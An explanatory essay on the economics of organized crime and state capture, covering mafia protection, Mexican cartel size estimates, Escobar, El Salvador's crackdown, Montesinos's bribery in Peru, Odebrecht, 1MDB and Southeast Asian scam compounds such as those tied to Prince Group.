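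Impostors can exploit the Mafia's reputation for violence. Smith and Varese, in *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, model what happens when "fakers" demand money in the Mafia's name. In an invented example, a man asks a shopkeeper for €500. A real mafioso would answer a refusal with €20,000 of damage, and an impostor would do nothing. The shopkeeper is better off paying if there is more than a 1 in 40 chance that the man is real, so impostors can profit. But each new impostor gives shopkeepers more reason to refuse, and when a shopkeeper refuses a real mafioso, the mafioso has to burn down the shop or lose his reputation.

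Mafia groups guard their name as a company guards a trademark. Gambetta, quoted in Mises Daily, compared joining the mafia to receiving a licence to supply protection. A mafioso may not introduce himself as one to another member, so a third man who knows both has to do it.

Whether this trade counts as protection is debatable. Smith and Varese's shopkeepers pay because they fear the collector, which is extortion, while Gambetta's cattle breeder was buying something he wanted. A gang can both extort and sell protection on the same street, and a frightened shopkeeper may tell the police, or himself, that he is paying for a service he wants.

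### Why violence rarely captures a market

A fearsome reputation is valuable, but it doesn't necessarily let the most violent group in a city take over its illegal trades. The firms Reuter studied in New York stayed small because they lacked courts, lenders and employees they could trust. A firm without lenders can grow only out of its own profits. This matters less to a heroin importer, who may double his capital in one deal, than to an illegal lottery, which has to keep a large cash reserve.

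Reuter also explained why violence doesn't overcome these limits. A gang can drive out competitors only if it can find them, and most illegal markets have no fixed time or place. A reputation for violence can help a gang, but it also draws police attention. And violent criminals are not always willing to use violence on their own staff. In the 1960s, investigators bugged the office of Angelo de Carlo, a New Jersey mafioso, and heard that he suspected the manager of one of his lotteries of cheating him. He kept trying to confirm it but never punished the man.

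Gambetta and Reuter can both be right, because Gambetta was describing the people who sell protection and Reuter was describing the traders who might buy it. Bookmakers can come and go while a mafia family stays in the same town for generations. The family profits most from customers who can't move, such as shops, building sites and lemon groves.

### How many people work for Mexico's cartels?

The Mexican cartels look like an exception to Reuter's rule. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimates that they had 175,000 members in 2022, which would make them together the country's fifth-largest employer. But it counts 150 separate groups, of which the ten biggest have more than half the members and many have only about 200.

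Nobody can count cartel members directly, so the researchers worked backwards from their losses. They described the size of each cartel with an equation:

change in Cᵢ = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θCᵢ(sum of CⱼSᵢⱼ over its rivals) − ωCᵢ²

Here Cᵢ is the size of one cartel, Cⱼ the size of a rival and C the size of all cartels combined. The first term is recruitment, which grows with the cartel. The second is arrests. Police make a fixed number of arrests a week (η, about 110), so the more cartel members there are, the less likely each one is to be arrested. The third is killings by rivals, where Sᵢⱼ measures how fiercely two cartels fight. The last is dropouts, which matter only in very large groups.

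Mexico publishes how many people are murdered, missing or imprisoned, but not how many of them belonged to cartels. The researchers assumed that cartel members made up 10 percent of the dead and missing and 5 percent of the imprisoned, then found the cartel sizes and recruitment rate that best reproduced those losses. They estimated that cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022 (range 160,000 to 185,000).

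According to the study, the cartels would have collapsed if they had not recruited 350 to 370 people a week. The study's own figures suggest that this is too high. In 2021 the cartels lost about 6,500 members to fighting and 5,700 to arrest, or roughly 235 a week. They recruited 19,300, or about 370 a week, and grew by around 7,000. About 235 recruits a week would have been enough to replace their losses, and the other 135 or so seem to have let them grow.

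### Doubts about the estimate

The total depends heavily on the two assumed percentages. Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023), in a commentary published alongside the study, pointed out that if both percentages were twice as high, the cartels could all be twice as large and the model would work just as well. The published range allows for only modest errors in the percentages. The mathematician Rojas went further in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (2023). He argued that the losses can be used to estimate roughly how many people the cartels must recruit, but not how many members they have. A thousand recruits could be 1 percent of 100,000 members or 2 percent of 50,000.

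Other estimates are hard to compare because they count different people. The model estimates that the two largest cartels, Jalisco and Sinaloa, have about 47,000 members in Mexico. The security analyst Eduardo Guerrero put their core at 23,600, but he left out street dealers, extortion collectors and lookouts, according to the Mexican research group CASEDE. The head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration gave almost 45,000, but that included associates and brokers in more than 100 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How many people work for the Mexican drug cartels* (2023). The historian Benjamin Smith told the newspaper that the model leaves out police officers, soldiers and politicians on cartel payrolls. Mexico's then president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, rejected the study but gave no conclusive evidence, Mexico News Daily reported.

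The study's policy advice is weaker than its title suggests. In the model, doubling arrests still leaves the cartels 6 percent larger by 2027, with 8 percent more deaths, while halving recruitment cuts deaths by 25 percent. But Rojas noted that a government could do both. Caulkins and colleagues objected that the model treats cartel members as if they didn't respond to incentives, when their bosses could offer better pay. They calculated that a 1 percent rise in American drug prices would bring in $1.5 billion, or more than $8,500 for each of the 175,000 members.

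Fighting is dangerous for members. By the study's estimate, a member's risk of dying or disappearing in the conflict was about 3.7 percent a year. Prieto-Curiel (2025), in *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work*, simulated the lives of Mexican men born in 1990 who joined a cartel. In his model, rivals killed 41 percent of them, at an average age of about 34, while 34 percent went to prison and 25 percent retired without being jailed. The simulation uses the 2023 estimate as an input, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate.

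Drug trafficking did not always need so much killing. Before 2007, most of the drugs entering the United States illegally already came through Mexico, yet Mexico had about a third as many killings as in 2020. The usual explanation, according to Caulkins and colleagues, is that a few cartel leaders had a corrupt understanding with the ruling party. After the disputed 2006 election, the new president, Felipe Calderón, attacked the cartels, and the understanding broke down.

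### Pablo Escobar and extradition

Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín cartel in Colombia, used violence against the state. He had bribed and threatened officials for years, but a treaty allowed Colombia to extradite traffickers to the United States, where neither would help him. He and his allies called themselves "the Extraditables" and said they preferred a grave in Colombia to a cell in the United States.

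In April 1984 gunmen killed the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, who had exposed Escobar's drug business after Escobar won a seat in Congress. In response, the government began extraditing traffickers. In August 1989 gunmen killed Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to become president, who supported extradition. That November a bomb destroyed an airliner, killing all 107 people on board. The bombers were apparently trying to kill César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as candidate but was not on the flight. Escobar also paid for the murder of policemen and had prominent journalists kidnapped.

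The violence worked for a time. Gaviria became president and promised not to extradite traffickers who surrendered and confessed. In June 1991 the assembly writing a new constitution voted to ban the extradition of Colombians, and Escobar gave himself up the same day. He went to a comfortable prison that he had helped design, with guards he had chosen.

He kept this arrangement for 13 months. After the government learned that he had had associates killed inside the prison, it tried to move him in July 1992, and he escaped. By then he had made enemies of almost everyone who could have hidden him. A special police unit hunted him with American help. Los Pepes, a vigilante group that included some of his former partners, also hunted him, killed his associates and burned his property. Police shot him dead in Medellín in December 1993. The rival Cali cartel, which had relied more on bribes, took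 over much of his trade. Colombia restored extradition in 1997.

### El Salvador's mass arrests

The gangs of El Salvador, chiefly MS-13 and Barrio 18, made their money by extorting shops and bus companies in the neighbourhoods they controlled. In March 2022 they killed more than 80 people in a weekend. The killings followed the collapse of a secret pact between the gangs and the government, according to *El Salvador* (2026), a report in Orinoco Tribune, a left-wing outlet hostile to President Nayib Bukele. Other journalists have described such talks, which Bukele denies. If the gangs were trying to win better terms, they badly misjudged how he would respond.

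Congress declared a state of emergency that weekend and was still renewing it four years later. By October 2026 the authorities had detained 93,000 people, about one in 65 Salvadorans. Almost 90 percent had not been convicted, according to La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*. Bukele has acknowledged releasing about 8,000, and members of his cabinet called them a "margin of error".

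By official figures, El Salvador had 106 homicides per 100,000 people in 2015, about 18 in 2021 and fewer than two in 2024. Most of the fall came before the mass arrests began in 2022, and the later figures leave out people killed in clashes with the police. But the gangs did lose control of neighbourhoods they had run for decades. They had depended on everyone nearby knowing who they were, which made them easy to round up.

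Many other people were rounded up with them. Amnesty International counted at least 470 deaths in custody up to December 2025, and most of the dead had never been convicted (Búsqueda, *Denuncian cientos de muertes y miles de arrestos arbitrarios en las cárceles*). Amnesty accuses the state of crimes against humanity (Mateos, 2026, *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción*). The legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario had counted 554 deaths by August 2026 and said that 94 percent of the victims had no links to gangs (Buitrago, 2026, *Régimen de excepción de Bukele*). The government denies the accusations of torture and deaths in its prisons (Vanguardia, *A cuatro años de estado de excepción en El Salvador*).

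El Salvador went far beyond the doubling of arrests in the Mexican model, so its experience doesn't refute that model. Mexico would find El Salvador's mass detention very hard to copy. Detaining the same share of its population would mean locking up nearly two million people, about nine times the number of men now in its prisons. Mexican cartels also have far more weapons and money than the Salvadoran gangs did.

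### When does an armed group become a government?

States arrest gang members for demanding payments, but they also collect taxes by force. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges people for reducing it. By that standard, he argued, many European kings were racketeers, because they taxed their subjects to pay for protection from wars they had helped to start.

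Tilly described how this grew into government. A ruler who wanted to defeat neighbouring rulers needed money, so he had to disarm rivals at home, protect the merchants and landowners who supported him, and tax everyone he could reach. Collecting taxes took officials, records and courts. Regular taxes also let him borrow, which Reuter's bookmakers could not do. Taxpayers could bargain in return, and over centuries they won rights that gangs do not give their victims. Tilly was writing about Europe and warned against assuming that newer states had formed the same way, since many of them got their armies and weapons from abroad.

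Two more recent cases show that an armed group also needs to govern territory, face a weakened opponent and win recognition abroad. In Eritrea, a rebel movement fought Ethiopia for three decades and ran schools and clinics in the areas it held. It won in 1991, when the Ethiopian government was collapsing under attack from other rebels as well. Ethiopia's new rulers accepted a referendum on independence, which the United Nations observed in 1993, and other countries then recognised the new state. In Afghanistan, the Taliban taxed trade and ran their own courts in the countryside for years before they took Kabul in August 2021, as American troops were leaving. No country recognised their government until Russia did in July 2025.

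Both groups held territory, replaced looting with regular taxes, settled disputes, and outlasted an opponent that had weakened or lost its foreign backers. Both also had a political cause that people would fight for without pay. Some armed groups achieve only part of this. The militias that guard scam sites in Myanmar, for example, control land but are not recognized as governments. Escobar wanted the Colombian state to leave him alone and never tried to replace it. He still needed its laws to keep him out of an American prison.

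## How do criminals and companies buy officials and states?

Pablo Escobar wanted to change the law that let Colombia extradite him to the United States. Most people who bribe officials want only an exception to the law, like a driver who bribes a policeman to avoid a speeding fine.

### Buying a favour and buying the law

In *State Capture in Transition*, the political scientist Joel Hellman and the economist Daniel Kaufmann distinguish administrative corruption, in which people pay to change how officials apply a rule, from state capture, in which they pay to shape the rule itself. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the bribe. If a company pays a minister millions to exempt it from a regulation, that is administrative corruption, but if it pays a legislator a small sum to rewrite the regulation, that is the beginning of state capture. Many people now use "state capture" more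 broadly, to include private influence over appointments and contracts as well as laws.

In 1999 interviewers working for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development met managers of about 3,600 firms in 22 post-communist countries. Few managers would admit to bribing a minister, so the interviewers asked about "firms like yours". They also asked whether the sale of laws, decrees, court rulings, central bank decisions and influence over parties had seriously affected the manager's business. *Far From Home* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2002) gives each country a score, from 24 percent in Azerbaijan to 2 percent in Belarus and Uzbekistan, with 12 percent in Moldova. The table labels the score as the share of firms that engaged in capture, but a note describes it as the average share that capture affected. The scores are therefore better for ranking countries than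 for counting corrupt firms. Even the ranking needs care, because a dictator may not need to sell laws and managers may be afraid to talk about him.

In the countries with the most state capture, firms that paid to shape the rules grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to have gained more secure property rights. In countries with little capture, such firms gained almost nothing. Capture also harmed everyone else, and *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) estimated that in high-capture countries it reduced the growth of firms as a whole by about ten percentage points over three years.

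The firms that bought laws tended to be newcomers. Large old companies had government connections from the communist period, so they did not have to pay for influence. Newcomers lacked these connections and could not rely on the courts, so they paid officials to protect their property. The survey can't show how much of their growth came from bribery, since a firm that is already growing fast has more money for bribes. But ordinary administrative bribes brought firms no particular benefit, which suggests that having more money for bribes is not the only reason the firms that bought laws grew faster.

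### Vladimiro Montesinos's price list

Vladimiro Montesinos was expelled from the Peruvian army, accused of selling secrets to the United States, and then worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. In 1990 the new president, Alberto Fujimori, a political novice without a real party, made him his adviser and put him in charge of the intelligence service. Montesinos was inside the state, whereas the first research on state capture concerned businessmen outside it. One of the concept's originators, writing for the development organisation R4D, notes that many scholars now count state leaders and parties as possible captors.

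Montesinos kept receipts, made the people he bribed sign contracts and filmed them taking the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid in the last three years of the regime, when he was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

| Who was paid | Typical monthly bribe | Total a month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 |
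| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million at the larger channels | over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because many of the payments to them are missing from the records. Even so, bribing the most-watched television channel alone cost about five times as much as bribing all the opposition politicians together.

Montesinos had to pay television owners more than judges partly because the owners were richer, but McMillan and Zoido think their bargaining power mattered more. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could choose from 69 opposition members, so he could replace anyone who asked for too much. He bought twelve who switched parties and five who stayed in their parties and spied for him. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the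 five judges. But he needed every popular television channel, because a single one could broadcast what the others concealed. Each owner could therefore demand a large part of what the whole scheme was worth.

The second reason concerns what viewers know about one another. A citizen who learns that the government is corrupt gains little by protesting alone. If he sees the evidence on television, he knows that millions of others have seen it too, and that they know he has. McMillan and Zoido express the importance of this with V(M, J), the value to Montesinos of controlling the media (M) and the judges (J), where 1 means control and 0 means none. They argue that

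V(1,1) > V(1,0) + V(0,1), with V(0,1) = 0

In words, judges added to the value of controlling the media, but were worth nothing without it.

The prices reflect what Montesinos was willing to pay and how hard each seller could bargain. They don't directly measure how well judges, legislators or journalists restrain a government, and Peru is only one case. Montesinos also didn't try to buy everyone. He thought *El Comercio*, a serious newspaper with a print run of 80,000, had too few readers to worry about, and its owners, who valued their reputation, might have refused a bribe anyway.

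### How the tape got out

Montesinos could not take a disloyal politician to court, so he needed other ways to enforce his bargains. He paid monthly, which gave people a reason to stay loyal, and kept the videos as a threat. Since the videos could also destroy President Fujimori, he could not safely dismiss Montesinos.

Baruch Ivcher, who owned the second-largest television channel, reportedly turned down $19 million and broadcast reports on torture and on Montesinos's income. In 1997 the government took away his citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a compliant judge gave control of it to minority shareholders. This silenced Ivcher but caused protests in Lima and condemnation abroad, so Montesinos had good reason to pay the other owners instead.

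On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played one of the videos at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N, a small cable channel owned by *El Comercio*, showed the video repeatedly. The bribed channels eventually covered it too, perhaps because too many people already knew. Kouri helped spread the story by going on television to claim the money was a loan.

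Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Police caught Montesinos in Venezuela, where he had had plastic surgery. More than 1,400 people in his network faced criminal charges. His archive had helped keep accomplices loyal, but it also gave prosecutors evidence against nearly all of them.

### Silver or lead

Montesinos preferred bribing people to killing them, though he also ran death squads. Colombian traffickers offered officials *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models how bribes and violence work together.

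Suppose an official earns $50,000 a year, and a corrupt deal would cost him $10,000 in guilt and risk. A gang that can only pay must offer at least $10,000. Now suppose it also threatens him with something he would give $6,000 to avoid. The deal still costs him $10,000, but refusing costs $6,000, so a bribe of $4,000 is enough. In general, he accepts if

b ≥ c − p

where b is the bribe, c the cost to him of the corrupt deal and p the punishment for refusing.

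The threat costs the gang little because the gang has to carry it out only if the official refuses. Even gangs with little to gain therefore find it worthwhile to corrupt officials, and corruption becomes more common. The threat also leaves the official worse off whether he refuses or accepts. If he refuses, he has his salary less the punishment, or $44,000. If he accepts, he has $50,000 plus $4,000 less $10,000, which is also $44,000.

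People considering public office can see this, so in the model those who could earn more than $44,000 elsewhere stay away, and the ablest candidates drop out first. Higher salaries would bring some of them back, but the salaries might have to be very large to make up for a threat of death. Giving officials control of more money or contracts can also lower the quality of those who take office, because gangs then have more reason to threaten them.

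In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army involved in the drug trade, demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors. Two months later it had killed two mayors, and 222 had resigned. This shows that threats can force out many officials with few killings, but not that worse mayors replaced them. The model also measures ability by what someone could earn elsewhere, which leaves out people who enter politics because they want to fight the gangs. And it assumes that the gang makes one final offer, whereas Montesinos haggled with a congressman who refused $5,000 a month and got $20,000.

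Threats need not be violent. Dal Bó and colleagues count lawsuits and smear campaigns as threats, and Montesinos used both. He also used films of officials in a brothel where his agents had installed hidden cameras. The model suggests a reason to give officials some legal immunity where courts are weak. Immunity protects corrupt officials, but it also protects honest ones from false charges.

### Odebrecht and the price of a contract

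The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht paid so many bribes for contracts that it set up a department to handle them, the Division of Structured Operations. According to American prosecutors, it paid about $788 million in bribes between 2001 and 2016, on more than 100 projects in 12 countries. They put the resulting payments and profits at about $3.3 billion, roughly four times the bribes.

The builder Odebrecht paid bribes of only about 1 percent of a project's final cost, according to *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2021). Much of the benefit came after it had won the work, because other companies can't bid on later changes to a contract. A builder with friends in government can therefore bid low and then ask for more. The cost of projects on which Odebrecht paid bribes rose by about 70 percent, compared with about 6 percent for its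 other projects. On a road first priced at $100 million, that would mean about $1.7 million in bribes and $70 million in extra spending. Some of the extra money paid for real work, and Odebrecht may have chosen to bribe on projects that were likely to change anyway, so the $70 million is not the return on the bribe.

Most of this was buying favours, but Odebrecht's petrochemical company, Braskem, also paid for Brazilian laws that reduced its taxes. The two companies pleaded guilty in an American court in December 2016 and agreed to penalties of billions of dollars. Odebrecht sought protection from its creditors in 2019. In October 2024 a Peruvian court sentenced the former president Alejandro Toledo to more than 20 years in prison for taking bribes from Odebrecht. Toledo had become president after Fujimori, and in 2004 he told an interviewer that he could not remove the judges whom Montesinos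 had corrupted because he respected the independence of the courts.

Brazilian courts later undid much of the case. Marcelo Odebrecht, the former chief executive, had served time in prison and under house arrest, but in 2024 a Supreme Court judge annulled the proceedings against him after finding that the prosecutors and the original trial judge had colluded.

### Jho Low

Low Taek Jho, known as Jho Low, was a Malaysian businessman in his late twenties when the government set up the state investment fund 1MDB in 2009. He had studied in America and knew the stepson of the new prime minister, Najib Razak. Low had no post at 1MDB, but he chose many of its deals and told its managers what to do. American prosecutors say that he and others diverted more than $4.5 billion from it.

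Najib's approval made this possible. He chaired the fund's board of advisers, and its rules required his written consent for major transactions. Low claimed to know what the prime minister wanted, and when his plans came back with Najib's signature, managers had good reason to believe him. The fund had money to steal because it borrowed for development. The American bank Goldman Sachs raised $6.5 billion for it in 2012 and 2013, and later admitted its part in a scheme that paid more than $1 billion in bribes to officials in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi.

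About $700 million reached Najib's own bank accounts. He said it was a gift from Saudi royalty and that Low had deceived him. In December 2025 a Malaysian judge rejected both claims, found that Low had acted as Najib's proxy, and sentenced Najib to 15 years in prison, on top of a sentence he was already serving. Low denies wrongdoing and was still a fugitive at the time.

Low worked with a real government and state fund, whereas MacGregor had to invent a country to sell. Low needed only to convince or serve one powerful man, Najib, and then show everyone else that he had done so. His influence lasted only as long as Najib held office.

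### The Guptas and Plahotniuc

The Gupta brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh, moved from India to South Africa in the 1990s and built a business in computers, mining and media. They employed a son of Jacob Zuma, who became president in 2009. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, said that in October 2015 one of the brothers offered him the post of finance minister and 600 million rand, then about $45 million, if he cooperated. He refused. The family denied making the offer, but a judicial inquiry led by Raymond Zondo accepted Jonas's account. The inquiry linked state capture to about 57 billion rand of public contracts, mostly at the state's rail and electricity companies.

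The Guptas started a newspaper and a television channel, but they did not control the rest of the press. In 2017 South African journalists published a large set of their leaked emails. That December Cyril Ramaphosa beat Zuma's preferred candidate for leader of the ruling party by 179 votes out of about 4,700, and two months later the party forced Zuma to resign. By then the Guptas had left the country. In 2021 South Africa's highest court jailed Zuma for contempt after he refused to testify to the inquiry. Police in Dubai arrested Atul and Rajesh Gupta in 2022, but a court there refused to extradite them. No South African court had tried any of the brothers by the end of 2025.

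Vladimir Plahotniuc, then Moldova's richest man, used methods closer to those of Montesinos. He owned some of the country's main television channels and dominated the Democratic Party, which won only 19 of the 101 seats in parliament in 2014. Members of other parties then joined or supported it, and by 2016 it led the government. His opponents said he also controlled prosecutors and judges. In the same years, Moldova was dealing with a fraud in which about $1 billion, an eighth of its annual output, disappeared from three banks.

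No party won a majority in the election of February 2019. That June the pro-Russian Socialists and a pro-European alliance formed a government to remove Plahotniuc, though they agreed on little else. The Democrats refused to leave office for a week, but Russia, the European Union and the United States all supported the new coalition, and Plahotniuc fled. Greek police arrested him in July 2025, and Greece extradited him that September to stand trial over the bank fraud, which he denies organising.

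### What made influence last or fail?

Newspaper reports alone rarely forced these people from power. In July 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of millions of dollars had reached Najib's accounts. He dismissed his deputy and replaced the attorney general, and the new attorney general cleared him. He stayed in power for almost three more years, until voters ended his coalition's 61 years in government. Montesinos fell within weeks of a press report, but the report included a video, and Fujimori had just won an election that many people thought he had rigged.

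Zuma in South Africa and Plahotniuc in Moldova lost power because their rivals had a way to take it. Zuma's opponents could replace him inside his own party, and Plahotniuc's could outvote him in parliament. Survey evidence fits this pattern. Hellman and Kaufmann found much less capture in post-communist countries with more civil liberties, at any given pace of economic reform, and countries that changed governments more often reformed faster. But capture can also weaken civil liberties, so the influence may run both ways. In Cambodia, where the ruling party faces little opposition, the chairman of Prince Group advised prime ministers while, according to American prosecutors, his company ran scam compounds.

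A captor can't easily buy foreign prosecutors, because he has no influence over their careers. American prosecutors sued to recover 1MDB's assets in 2016, while Malaysia's own authorities were still protecting Najib. Foreign prosecutors can seize money abroad and fine the banks and companies involved, but they can't remove a government, and suspects may stay out of reach in another country, as South Africa found with the Guptas.

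All these captures became public scandals, but captures that never become scandals are harder to study. Some are lawful, because people who write the rules can legalise what they want to do. A 2004 survey of business executives in 104 countries found that capture was common in many rich countries where ordinary bribery was rare. The survey relied on executives' opinions and counted lawful influence, so we can't tell from it how much of this capture was illegal.

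## How do the scam compounds of Southeast Asia work?

A scam compound is a guarded site where many workers, some of them held captive, defraud people online. Compounds need corrupt officials more than most criminal businesses do, because nobody can hide a walled site with thousands of people in it. Many began as casinos. Cambodia banned online gambling in 2019, and the pandemic then kept Chinese visitors away, which left gambling bosses with empty buildings, good internet connections and staff used to dealing with customers online.

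### Recruiting and holding workers

Operators recruit many of their workers by advertising well-paid jobs in customer service or technical support. When the recruits arrive, the operators take their documents and phones, stop them from leaving, fine them and beat them, according to the US Treasury Department's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*. Some also use debt bondage, charging workers for expenses such as travel and lodging and holding them until they pay. Former workers have described daily quotas for the number of people they had to approach, according to the department's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*.

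Operators also confined people who had joined willingly. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Koreans who voluntarily joined Chinese-run scam syndicates in Cambodia sentenced to prison* describes two of them from court records. In December 2024 someone on Telegram offered a South Korean who used the alias Su-yeong a lucrative office job abroad and a free flight. Su-yeong worked in Cambodia from January to April 2025, about 80 hours a week with no day off. Managers regularly went through Su-yeong's phone and barred most members of the gang from leaving the compound. The second recruit worked for a different gang, in an office with guards at the entrance, and lived without Wi-Fi. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Su-yeong to three years in prison and the other recruit to four.

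It is hard to tell from outside who is a criminal and who is a captive, because a defendant has good reason to say that someone forced him, and a person who came willingly may find that he can't go home.

Locking workers in makes it much harder for them to inform on their employers, a danger that Reuter saw in every employee. It also keeps wages down. The second recruit had expected more than $2,000 a month but earned $5,000 in about three months.

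### Friendship first, investment later

The best-known fraud in the compounds is "pig butchering", named after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter because the scammer builds up the victim's affection before taking their money. A worker sends a friendly message to a stranger and builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months. He mentions that he has done well from an investment and offers to help the victim do the same. The victim sends money, usually in cryptocurrency, to what looks like a trading website. The scammers control the site, so they can make it show any profit they like. They take as much as they can persuade the victim to deposit, then stop replying.

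Su-yeong was a "chatter", the worker who exchanges messages with victims. Posing as a possible romantic partner, Su-yeong told three Koreans about a fortune made by investing in SpaceX and said that similar investments could earn about 6 percent a day. At that rate money doubles in 12 days, whereas Charles Ponzi promised to double it in 90. Most people would laugh at such an offer from a stranger, but the victims thought the person making it was falling in love with them.

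The compounds provide chatters with equipment and instructions. American prosecutors say that Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, had "phone farms" with thousands of phones and millions of mobile numbers. The indictment also describes advice against using profile photographs of women who looked too beautiful, because victims might suspect a fake. At one site near Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, officials showed reporters a mock Singaporean police station, which fraudsters had allegedly used to impersonate the police. It was a set like the fake betting shop in Maurer's book, except that victims would see it on a screen.

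### Landlords, operators, guards and payment handlers

Several businesses can share one compound. A landlord owns the site and rents space to operators, who run the frauds and recruit workers to chat with victims. Guards stop the workers from leaving and outsiders from entering, and payment handlers collect the victims' money and pass it on.

One person may do several of these jobs. According to IANS's *US sanctions Cambodia, Myanmar scam enablers*, the American government alleges that Zhao Hui, a Chinese-born Cambodian, leased a compound from Prince Group and paid protection fees to its chairman, Chen Zhi. It alleges that Zhao also owned a second compound, where he managed leases and took part in scams himself. In June 2026 the Treasury Department named two men as major investors in another Prince Group compound and said a third had worked on its payment systems. Huione Group, a Cambodian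 financial company, laundered much of the money from compounds in the region.

A landlord has an advantage over his tenants because he can collect rent whichever scam succeeds and claim that he knew nothing about what went on inside. Prosecutors say that Chen kept ledgers recording which fraud was running in which room, which, if true, would make it hard for him to claim ignorance.

In eastern Myanmar, across the border from Thailand, armed groups provide the compounds' land and guards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that leaders of one militia, the Karen National Army, traffic people into the area and sell utilities to the compounds' operators. Its commander, Saw Chit Thu, and a Chinese businessman, She Zhijiang, created one of the largest compounds, at Shwe Kokko. The Standard's *US sanctions Myanmar armed group leader over scam links* (2026) reports that the US Treasury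 accuses another militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, of guarding compounds and joining in violence against the people trapped inside. The operators can't easily move, which makes them the kind of customer that Gambetta's mafia families preferred.

A compound uses the four skills that criminals rely on in place of legitimacy, but directs them at different people. Chatters exploit the trust of victims abroad, who pay willingly, while the violence falls mostly on the workers. Managers control information by imposing aliases and inspecting phones, so neither victims nor workers can easily tell the police who is in charge. The other three skills depend on corruption, because locked gates would not stop police who had orders to enter.

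### How many workers, and how much money?

Nobody has counted the workers. In August 2023 the United Nations human rights office, relying on what it called credible sources rather than a survey, said that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be working in scams against their will. In April 2025 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put the annual profits of the region's scam centres at just under $40 billion. Researchers often estimate such totals by multiplying a guess at the number of workers by a guess at what each brings in, so an error in either guess carries over to the total. If 220,000 people brought in $40 billion, each would have to bring in about $500 a day, every day of the year.

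The American government estimates that scammers based in Southeast Asia took at least $10 billion from Americans in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2023. The Treasury Department does not explain its calculation. Victims worldwide reported $5.8 billion of cryptocurrency investment fraud to the FBI in 2024, so the estimate must include either other kinds of scam or a large allowance for unreported losses. Such an allowance is reasonable, because many victims are ashamed, but its size is uncertain. The State Department's estimate for 2025 is $18.2 billion, though some of the increase may come from better measurement.

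Individual cases are smaller and easier to check. The table converts the Korean police figures at the exchange rate used in Su-yeong's case.

| Case | Victims | Total taken | Average | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su-yeong's scheme | 3 | $1.4 million | $467,000 | Court records |
| Americans defrauded from Jin Bei, a group of Cambodian compounds | 259 | $18 million | $69,000 | FBI investigation |
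| Cambodian phone-scam rings, 2025 to mid-2026 | 450 reported cases | $48 million | $107,000 | Korean police reports |
| Chui Kok Wa's operation in Madagascar | 74 cryptocurrency wallets | $517,000 | $7,000 | Indictment, not proved |

Most victims probably lose less than these averages, because people who lose a lot are more likely to go to the police and prosecutors are more likely to pursue large thefts. Even so, the money from one victim can pay for a lot of labour. Suppose a chatter who earns $1,700 a month keeps up 50 conversations at once, so that each costs $34 a month in wages. If a successful conversation brings in $69,000, the operator covers those wages as long as one month of conversation in about 2,000 leads to a payment. The figure of 50 conversations is invented, and rent, guards and bribes would raise the cost several times over. But the calculation shows why compounds can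 keep talking to people for a long time and, unlike Herley's email scammer, have little need to filter out doubters. The chatbots that some gangs now use further reduce the cost of talking to doubters.

### Prince Group

The American case against Prince Group gives the fullest account of who may be making money from the compounds, although courts have not tested most of its claims.

Chen Zhi was born in China and moved to Cambodia, where he founded Prince Group in about 2015. It grew into one of the country's largest conglomerates, with interests in property, banking and entertainment, and Chen became an adviser to the prime minister. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he had the Jin Bei Group set up in 2016 to run gambling websites for Chinese customers, and Jin Bei began operating scam compounds in 2020. American prosecutors date the scams earlier. Their indictment quotes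 an associate boasting that the group made more than $30 million a day in 2018 from pig butchering and related business. That would be about $11 billion a year, but the associate may have exaggerated, and the "related business" may have included gambling.

On 14 October 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed charges of wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy against Chen. The Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* alleges that Chen helped to manage the compounds himself, kept photographs of beatings and in one case told subordinates that their victims should not be "beaten to death". It also alleges that he and his executives bribed officials to avoid police raids. Prince Group denied the accusations against the company and its chairman.

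The government also asked a court to let it keep 127,271 bitcoin, already in its custody, that it said Chen had controlled. The coins were worth about $15 billion at the time, nearly a third of what Cambodia's economy produces in a year.

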